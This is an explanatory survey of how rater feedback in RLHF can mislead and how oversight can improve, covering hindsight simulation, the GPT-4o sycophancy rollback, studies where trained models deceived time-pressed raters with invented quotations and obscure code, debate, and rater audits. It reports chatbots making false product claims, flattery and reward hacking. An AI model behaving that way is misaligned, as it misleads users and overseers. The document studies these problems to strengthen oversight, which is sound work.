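Take a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution. A set that has it is worth 1 to the customer, and a set without it is worth −1. The customer can't see the resolution, but after talking to the shop's chatbot believes with probability *q* that the set has it. A foresight rating then reflects

$$q \times 1 + (1 - q) \times (-1) = 2q - 1$$

When the customer is 50% sure that the television has 8K resolution, it looks worth 0. If the chatbot says that it has 8K resolution and the customer becomes 95% sure, it looks worth 0.9, whatever its real resolution. Training on foresight ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for making the claim. If the customer instead gives the rating after having the television at home, the rating depends on the real resolution. The claim can then affect the rating only by changing what the customer buys, and a false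 claim that leads to a bad purchase lowers the rating.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is made a target. The problem resembles the hidden failures in the previous section, but here the person also acts on the mistaken belief and suffers the consequences.

### The shop, the restaurant guide and the course adviser

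Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise customers on online shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the customer had a requirement and a choice of three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see a table of the features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer could not see it and had to ask.

The researchers measured how well each customer did with a number that they call true utility:

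- A customer who buys nothing scores 0.
- A customer whose purchase does not meet the requirement scores −1.
- Any other customer scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) simulated the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy from each, and chose the shop whose service it preferred. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each setting and used them to train two small models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). In ordinary RLHF, the simulated customer compared the shops right after the conversations, while in reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) it first learned a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement.

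The results for Llama 2 in the shop were:

| Training method | When the customer judged | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reward model | Straight away | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With a reward model | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Straight away | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

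When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but true utility fell to an average of −0.71. At least 71% of customers therefore bought something unsuitable, since no other result scores below zero. On average, customers would have done better by buying nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the table did not specify this, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the suitable set at $1,438. Satisfaction and utility also diverged in the restaurant and course settings.

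The effects extended somewhat beyond shopping. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, Llama 3 averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific. Each played a customer in one of ten shopping scenarios, half with a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half with one trained on simulated hindsight. Participants asked about features or prices, received answers the model had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used as a measure of regret.

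| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained on them.

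The experiment differs greatly from ordinary use. The products were invented, the participants spent about five minutes on the task, and nobody lost money on a bad purchase. There were also only ten scenarios, so many people judged the same prepared answers and the study tested far fewer than 200 different conversations.

The training used only simulated customers. To check them, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a simulator that agrees with the majority only 75% of the time would match all ten in about 6% of such tests.

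The experiment also didn't test consequences that nobody could have looked up at the time of the rating, such as whether a course leads to a job. The televisions' features were in the table before anyone gave a rating, so a developer could have solved the problem by showing raters the table.

### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes help even when they are inaccurate. The simulator can work without seeing the conversation, so a chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome of a purchase by making false claims about the product. They tested whether less accurate simulations still help by replacing the large simulator with Llama 2 itself. In training with a reward model, true utility was 0.12 with Llama 2 as the simulator, 0.18 with the large simulator and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

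Whether this would hold elsewhere depends on the kind of error. If a simulator is right 80% of the time about whether a product is suitable, and its mistakes are random, a suitable product appears to be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average and an unsuitable one −0.6. The errors shrink the gap between them but preserve the order, so training still favours suitable products.

If a simulator always treats an unspecified feature as present, recommending the cheap television with the unknown resolution earns the highest rating every time, and training teaches the chatbot to recommend it. The policy then exploits a fixed mistake in the simulator, much as a policy can exploit a flawed reward model, even though the chatbot hasn't influenced the simulator.

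In the test with Llama 2, a weaker simulator was good enough for a task whose outcome depends on a few entries in a table. A simulated career change or course of medical treatment could contain much larger systematic errors, and the developer would need real outcomes to find them. The paper's theorem on hindsight covers how far ahead the rater can see but has no term for errors in the simulator.

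### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

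Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results looked good, and so did most of the automated tests, but none of the tests specifically tracked flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later described this as "the wrong call". The user trial measured much the same immediate approval as the new reward did, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that users enjoyed.

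OpenAI said in a shorter statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It lists several changes that may have contributed but doesn't estimate how much of the effect came from the thumbs data. It also doesn't report how users who acted on the flattering answers fared, or how they would have rated those answers later.

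### Waiting for real outcomes

Some consequences appear almost at once. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and complains, the complaint provides some hindsight about the answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on such messages. A program shows the model the user's reply and recalculates the probability of each word in the original answer. Words that become less probable likely contributed to the problem, and training makes the model less likely to produce them. This method only detects faults that the user notices and mentions during the conversation.

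*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser extension that prompts users to rate a conversation with a chatbot, then to rate it again when a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating 40 times, lowering it in 32 of those cases. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

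The study is too small to show how often this happens. More than two thirds of the captured conversations were about homework, and the arrival of an email doesn't prove the user acted on the advice. The fall in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers also tested four other kinds of rating.

Some outcomes take much longer to appear than others. Code in daily use may crash within hours, but a security hole can go unnoticed for years. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that rate, an outcome that took six months to appear would concern a version that OpenAI had already replaced twice. It could still help show which raters had judged well, but it would come late for correcting the model that gave the answer.

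The theorem by Liang and colleagues helps estimate how long a rater might have to wait. It assumes that later benefits count for less and that there is a limit to how good or bad any one period can be. If each month counts 10% less than the month before, up to 35% of the largest possible difference between two answers can still arise after the first 10 months, and up to 0.5% after 50 months. The effects of advice about a career or a research agenda may take that long or longer to appear, and people may still disagree about whether the advice worked.

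### The answer that nobody tried

In RLHF, raters usually judge which of two answers is better, but a user can often follow only one. Suppose an assistant suggests two restaurants and the user eats at the first. Whether the dinner is good or terrible, the user still can't be sure which restaurant was better. The outcome is evidence about one answer, so it only partly checks the comparison.

This caused a failure in the shopping experiment. A simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had suitable models at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model was suitable. The customer bought it and found that the racks were indeed adjustable. The purchase scored only 0.81 (770/950) because the cheaper model would also have been suitable, but the customer had no way of knowing that. Liang and colleagues warn that this kind of training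 may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. A simulator could reveal the loss by also working out what would have happened with the other dishwasher, which is impossible with a real purchase.

Even an observed outcome is hard to interpret, because it depends partly on luck. Suppose treatment A cures 80% of patients with a certain illness and treatment B cures 60%. If one patient takes A and a similar patient takes B, only A's patient recovers in 32% of cases, and only B's patient recovers in 12%. So when only one of them recovers, it is B's patient 27% of the time. A rater who sees A fail may mark down the recommendation to use it, even though A was the better choice, a mistake that psychologists call outcome bias.

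Developers can reduce both problems by randomly assigning many people to different answers and comparing the averages. A trial with about 80 patients on each treatment would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A and B at the usual significance level. It would need more than 9,000 patients on each to distinguish cure rates of 62% and 60%.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a trial of this kind with 2,302 people in the UK. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the advice groups said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. The control group allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the advice from that of a friendly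 chat or the passage of time. However, the study shows only an average effect, as a drug trial does.

Randomised studies can also show where immediate reactions mislead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided doing so. After a month, the relationship-seeking AI had not improved their social connectedness, mental health or general well-being.

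### Training on resolved forecasts

Forecasts avoid the problem of the untried answer. If one forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and another gives it 40%, both can be scored against the same outcome. Developers don't have to wait for the outcome, because they can use events that have already happened but are too recent to be in the model's training data, and show the model only news from before those events.

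In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2025) used real outcomes to train Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. They work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generates such training data. The model was trained on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events in the news, most of them days or weeks away. If it gave an event the probability *p*, the reward was log *p* if the event happened and log(1 − *p*) if it didn't.

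Under this rule, exaggerating a forecast lowers its average score. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average and a forecast of 90% scores −0.76. The model made four forecasts for each question, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the four.

Turtel and colleagues then tested the model on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They scored its forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

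| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model without this training | 0.211 | 0.191 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred. The improvement is substantial, but the untrained model did barely better than answering 50% every time.

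The outcomes can contain errors too, because a separate language model read later news and decided whether each event had happened. Its mistakes could follow a pattern, although Turtel and colleagues treat them as noise because the model never saw the forecasts. If the press hardly covered an event, for example, the second model might conclude that it never happened, and the forecaster would learn to give such events too low a probability.

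Luck also affects this kind of training. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, point out that bad reasoning has about an even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, so training often reinforces it. They generated about 52,000 questions from news articles. Most are harder to guess, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. More than 40% of the questions that passed their first checks contained the answer. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, so they had another model rewrite or reject those that revealed the answer.

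When Chandak and colleagues used only a version of the Brier score as the reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4%.

In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a model learned to search for its own evidence by training on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40%. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. The difference is too small to show which model forecasts better.

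Developers could apply the same approach to some advice by having the assistant predict the result. If it recommends rewriting a web page's code and predicts that the page will load in half the time, anyone can check after the change. A correct prediction would show that the assistant understood the rewrite's effect, but another change might have made the page even faster.

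## Work the rater can see but not assess

Even when every relevant fact is on the screen and the judgment doesn't depend on future events, a rater may lack the time or skill to use those facts. Suppose a rater has three minutes to judge an answer about a story of roughly 3,800 words (5,000 tokens). Reading the whole story would take 16 minutes at 240 words a minute, so the rater can read only about a fifth of it. For the rest, the rater has to search the story for phrases or rely on features of the answer, such as how sure it sounds and whether it includes quotations.

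How sure an answer sounds is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. An answer's assertiveness skewed people's estimates of how many factual errors it contained. The researchers also report preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

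### Three minutes per answer

Wen and colleagues measured how RLHF affects raters who are short of time. The first task used questions about long passages from a dataset called QuALITY, with the choices cut to two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five people working without a time limit had established which was correct. A language model picked an answer and argued for it, and a rater who could see the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles. They could run the program on their own inputs, and it counted as correct if it passed all the tests stored with the puzzle.

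The raters were better than many that developers use. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They kept 35 after a training round and dropped people who did badly, especially those who simply agreed with the model. For the programs, they kept 10 of 20 students after removing some for carelessness or for submitting verdicts that read like ChatGPT's. A correct verdict on a reading question paid $3 and a wrong one paid $1.50. On programs, a rater who was certain earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong.

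Each task used 250 questions, and the raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The reading experiment had two versions. One used a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts about arguments for such questions. The other used a general reward model, trained on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
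|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, the raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise.

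Lack of effort doesn't explain the result either. On the reading task, raters used their full three minutes with both models. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The result also wasn't due to a few gullible raters, since between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, made more errors when judging the trained model.

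The raters' written reasons show how training changed the model's work. On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one choice to defending the other. The trained model's arguments were consistent and its false quotations plausible. On one programming puzzle, both models' programs were wrong. The untrained model's program was clearly laid out, and the rater noticed that it ignored one of the conditions. The trained model's program was so tangled that the rater gave up on reading it and wrote three tests instead. It passed all three, but it passed 32.6% of the stored tests, compared with 58.1% for the program the rater had rejected.

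Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the true reward, which improved correctness and raised the false positive rate much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the damage, but part of the difference on the reading task has a simpler explanation. Training on the true reward there rewarded only the model's choice, not the quality of its argument, so the arguments left many raters unsure, and the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection.

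### A reward model that never saw the story

In 2025, three researchers who had planned to build on the reading experiment went through its code and concluded that the training was unrealistic because the raters could see the passage but the reward models could not. The appendix by Wen and colleagues confirms this, listing the question, the choices and the argument as inputs, but not the passage. Without the passage, a reward model has the hidden-context problem discussed earlier and can only reward arguments for sounding right.

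The policy was hardly better informed. To save memory, the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens. The critics had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of those used for training and 86.4% of those used for testing didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A policy that can't find the right answer can increase its reward only by arguing more persuasively for a guess. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

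They then ran a corrected version with the general reward model, giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. The original model could not take in that much text, so they used a newer one, Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before choosing and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy went from below 50% to about 70%.

In a further run, the critics kept the newer model and the new instructions but went back to giving the policy shortened passages and the reward model none. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage was clearly responsible for much of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas in the original set-up it had. Either the older model or the older instructions must therefore have contributed to the original fall, but the critics did not test these separately. Their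 measure is also narrower than the original claim. A policy whose accuracy stays flat while its arguments improve could still win more approval from people, and only a test with people could show whether it does.

The critics reran only one of the study's three experiments and did not repeat the human part. They pointed out that the code for the programming task cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task.

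In reply, Wen and colleagues said that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. The reward model was not given the passage because it was meant to stand in for people with too little time to check a long article. They said they had never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded deception as such, and that training software commonly cuts long texts. They accepted that where "unintended" deception begins is debatable.

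The reply is only partly convincing. Before training, raters with three minutes rejected 59% of the wrong answers in the task-specific experiment, so they were learning something from the passage, or at least from the arguments' faults. A reward model without the passage can't check quotations against it. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model hadn't seen the full text either, but software had shown them which quotations were genuine.

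The measurements of the raters still hold despite the criticism. Experienced readers who had the text in front of them accepted many more wrong answers after a model had learned to argue without regard to the truth. The criticism also affects the programming result less, though the reward there was based on only two easy tests per puzzle. The study can't show how often RLHF has this effect when the policy and the reward model both have the information they need. In the one corrected run, the policy could earn reward honestly and did so.

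### Giving raters help

A developer who can't give raters more time or training can give them an assistant. Researchers test whether the assistant helps by using questions whose answers they know but the raters don't. Ajeya Cotra proposed this kind of experiment, called sandwiching, in 2021. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes its three roles: a non-expert supervises a model they could not oversee unaided, the model does the work, and an expert who takes no part in the process evaluates the result. The method succeeds to the extent that the non-expert supervises as well as the expert would have.

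In an early test in 2022, Samuel Bowman and his co-workers let people discuss difficult questions with a language model. They did better than either the model alone or people without it. This looked like evidence that a non-expert can get reliable work out of an unreliable assistant just by questioning it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have followed a simple rule, which was to answer if they knew the answer and otherwise to accept the model's. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of all questions, including 70% of those the person doesn't know. The rule then gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%, which beats both of them, although nobody has evaluated anything.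 The advantage comes entirely from what the person knows and the model doesn't, so it shrinks as models learn more. (People may also have asked more follow-up questions when the question was harder, which would produce the same pattern.)

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments that made this rule less useful. In one, 192 people answered questions outside their knowledge with the help of GPT-4, which answered 75% of them correctly. The participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy on questions GPT-4 had got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a loss of 3 points on its right answers cancels a gain of 9 points on its wrong ones.

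In the other experiment, people read long answers by GPT-4 and could check them online. One group also received a research guide that GPT-4 had written to help them assess its claims. The guide did not help overall, and after their research both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Giving raters more time to search the web could therefore make them more confident in wrong verdicts.

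If an assistant is right 75% of the time, a rater who always agrees with it is also right 75% of the time. The oversight methods in these experiments therefore have to make raters more accurate than the assistant alone, and a comparison with unaided raters doesn't show whether they do.

### Two advisers instead of one

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and his co-workers proposed debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. They hoped that a lie would be easier to expose than to defend, because the judge can confirm a flaw once the other copy has pointed it out.

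*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results on debate, which were mixed. In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer questions about long texts that they couldn't fully access. In 2023 and 2024, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In another 2024 study, without such a hidden text, debate had no consistent benefit over letting the judges answer directly. The early successes therefore came more in cases where judges lacked facts than in cases where they lacked time or skill.

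Two later experiments used human judges who had opinions of their own. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim, and in others a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. In both formats, GPT-4o had access to reference sources and the judges could ask it questions.

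Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while sessions with a single adviser left it roughly where it was, at 60.0%. That flat average conceals two large and opposite effects, which can be worked out from the results for each group:

| Session | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the truth | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the falsehood | 230 | 61% | 37% |
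| Two advisers debating | 448 | 63% | 70% |

When an adviser argued for the wrong answer, about half of the judges who had started out right changed their minds. Judges also became overconfident. With one adviser, their Brier score was 0.335, worse than if they had always said 50%. It was better with debate, at 0.231.

Whether debate is better than a single adviser depends on how often the adviser is right. If judges reacted as they did in this experiment, an adviser who argued for the correct answer more than about 70% of the time would have led them to more correct verdicts than debate did. Many models are right that often on ordinary questions. But for training, the cases where a single adviser argues for a wrong answer (the middle row of the table) matter more than the average, because RLHF rewards a policy for finding more wrong answers that judges accept. In those cases, judges switched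 to or stayed with the wrong answer 63% of the time, compared with 30% in debate.

In experiments by Carro and colleagues, 507 people judged cases about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the dangers of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person judged only one case, so that earlier debates couldn't influence them. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

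After reading a debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The comparison somewhat favors debate because the judges in the debate group started well below 50%, so even a debate that confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy. The percentages imply about 92 judges in that group, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The experiment shows that debate changed people's minds in the right direction more often than in the wrong one, but it is weaker evidence that they ended up better than chance.

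Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate for a few minutes did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Confident verdicts were also more often right. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence. A developer could keep only the confident verdicts, but would then have none for many of the harder questions.

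Debate was less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman and colleagues had been more optimistic because their AI judges, which imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, outperformed the human judges on the COVID-19 claims, reaching 78.5%.

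Neither study trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts. This is a serious gap, because Wen's raters judged the model's answers much more accurately before training than after it. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 that did train debaters, using AI models as judges. In one, accuracy on mathematics improved, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In the other, training by debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. None of the work Carro and colleagues describe tested human judges with debaters trained this way.

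### Showing evidence without a verdict

An assistant can also find evidence or point out faults and leave the decision to the rater. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) tested several versions of such help at Google DeepMind. Raters checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. More careful raters had provided reference labels for these sentences. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

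The fact-checker matched the reference label on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority verdict of unaided raters matched it on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters were right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

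The researchers then tried ten ways of helping raters with the difficult sentences. Raters who saw the fact-checker's verdict, reasoning or confidence relied too much on the fact-checker, which was particularly harmful because it was bad at these sentences. When raters saw only the search results and selected quotations, they did better where the fact-checker was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that raters with this evidence were right on about 85% of the difficult sentences.

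As raters became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them perform worse than raters who had no help. If a developer tests an assistant on new raters and then uses it for a year, it could be making the ratings worse by the end of that year.

Evidence from the web helped these raters but made the people in Recchia's second experiment more confident in wrong answers. This may be because Recchia's participants were checking a long answer from a system they knew was usually right, so they began with a view to confirm. Jain's raters checked one sentence at a time, and the most effective form of help did not show them the fact-checker's judgment. The studies also used different tasks and models, so neither can settle why the results differed.

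Written criticism is more direct than evidence. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in code. People inserted bugs into programs and recorded them, so the researchers had known errors for the model to find. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. This fits a 2024 review of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, which found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help only where the people were better than the AI.

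Planted bugs are an imperfect test because people try to make them realistic, whereas training a policy on approval preserves the mistakes that raters miss. Wen and colleagues observe that most research on helping raters has not used misleading errors of this kind, except for a 2022 study of models' critiques of their own work.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one person to assess, however much time and help they get. A difficult diagnosis might involve the heart, the lungs or the immune system. A cardiologist may be unable to name the disease but still be sure it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from verdicts like this one.

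Their method applies to questions with a fixed number of options, *K*, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. A "yes" identifies the correct option, while a "no" rules out one wrong option. Because the specialist was picked at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

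Now compare the model's answers with the options that specialists have ruled out. If the model is right, its answer is never the excluded option. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the excluded one is 1/(*K* − 1). The specialists therefore catch only a known fraction of the model's errors, and multiplying by *K* − 1 recovers the total:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (K-1) \times (\text{share of answers that were ruled out})$$

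Specialists can estimate a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions without knowing the right answers. Suppose there are 300 questions with four options each, and specialists have ruled out one option on each question. If the model chose the excluded option on 30 of them, or 10%, its error rate is about 3 × 10% = 30%, and its accuracy is about 70%.

Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the developer needs more of them. Yin and colleagues show that to get an equally precise estimate, the number has to be larger by a factor of

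$$1 + \frac{K-2}{\text{accuracy}}$$

If raters can only rule out one option at a time, it takes about 3.9 of these exclusions to match the precision of one full answer when there are four options and the model is right 70% of the time. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it takes 71. This problem arose in a test on Japanese financial reports from 16 industries. Full answers put the model's accuracy at 19.4%, while exclusions alone, at 15 for every full answer, gave an estimate of 10.8% with a typical error of about 16 points. The method worked well on medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, where full answers gave 70.4%, exclusions 68.8%, and a weighted average of the two 69.7%.

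No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the exclusions from answers they already had, so every "no" was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies their effect. In the example with four options and 70% accuracy, suppose 5% of the exclusions rule out the correct option. The model then chooses the excluded option on 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 70% = 13% of questions, and the estimated accuracy falls to 61%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, and they point to existing methods for handling such labels.

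These specialists have one advantage over Wen's raters. They answer a question about the patient without seeing the model's answer or its reasons, so a model can't sway their judgment by being more persuasive.

Exclusions can also guide improvement. Yin and colleagues used them to score candidates in a search for better designs of systems that combine several calls to a language model. The selected designs did better on three benchmarks than designs people had devised. Yin and colleagues did not examine whether a policy trained heavily on exclusions would learn to exploit them.

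The method requires a list of options that is sure to contain the right one, and most requests to an assistant don't come with such a list. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open questions can be recast in this form. When a large online service fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault lies in theirs. But if the fault lies in how two components interact, all of them may truthfully answer "no".

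## Auditing raters against known answers

A developer can find out how often raters are wrong by giving them some outputs whose correct verdicts it already knows. Comparing the raters' verdicts with the correct ones gives the true and false positive rates, which the developer can't calculate from ordinary ratings.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose a developer pays 100 people to accept or reject an assistant's answers to factual questions. An audit of their work has six steps:

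1. Choose the items. The developer draws answers at random from those the current model has written and notes the type of each. If the model is right 95% of the time, 400 random answers include only about 20 wrong ones, so the developer also collects extra wrong answers and keeps a record of which they are.
2. Establish the correct verdicts. Specialists look up each answer with no time limit. Two of them work separately, and a third settles any disagreement.
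3. Hide the items in normal work. They appear on the same screen as everything else, in random positions, and the developer retires each one before raters start to recognise it.
4. Score the verdicts, keeping right answers and wrong answers apart. A rater who accepts everything scores 95% if 95% of the items are right, but has a false positive rate of 100%.
5. Estimate the error rates for each type of item.
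6. Act on the result. The developer may rewrite the instructions, retrain a rater, send some types of item to specialists or collect a batch of ratings again.

The specialists should not see the verdicts they are checking. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines whether the items AI systems recommend are in the catalogue they are supposed to come from. People labelled some of the items to check an AI judge, but their form showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases their labels towards it.

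Error rates by type matter because an overall rate can hide a systematic error. Suppose 100 of the audited answers are wrong, and 50 of these contain an invented quotation. Raters accept 30 of those 50 and 5 of the other 50. The overall false positive rate is 35%, but it is 60% for answers with an invented quotation and 10% for the rest. The developer could prevent most of these errors by having software check quotations, but a developer who hadn't recorded which answers contained quotations would see only the overall rate.

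### Where the known answers come from

| Source of the answer | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items, reused with many raters | Each rater's care and basic skill | Specialists' time once, and raters' time at every use | Skill on hard cases, if the answers are obvious |
| Planted errors | How often raters catch a particular kind of mistake | Little, because whoever plants the error knows where it is | Mistakes that nobody thought to plant |
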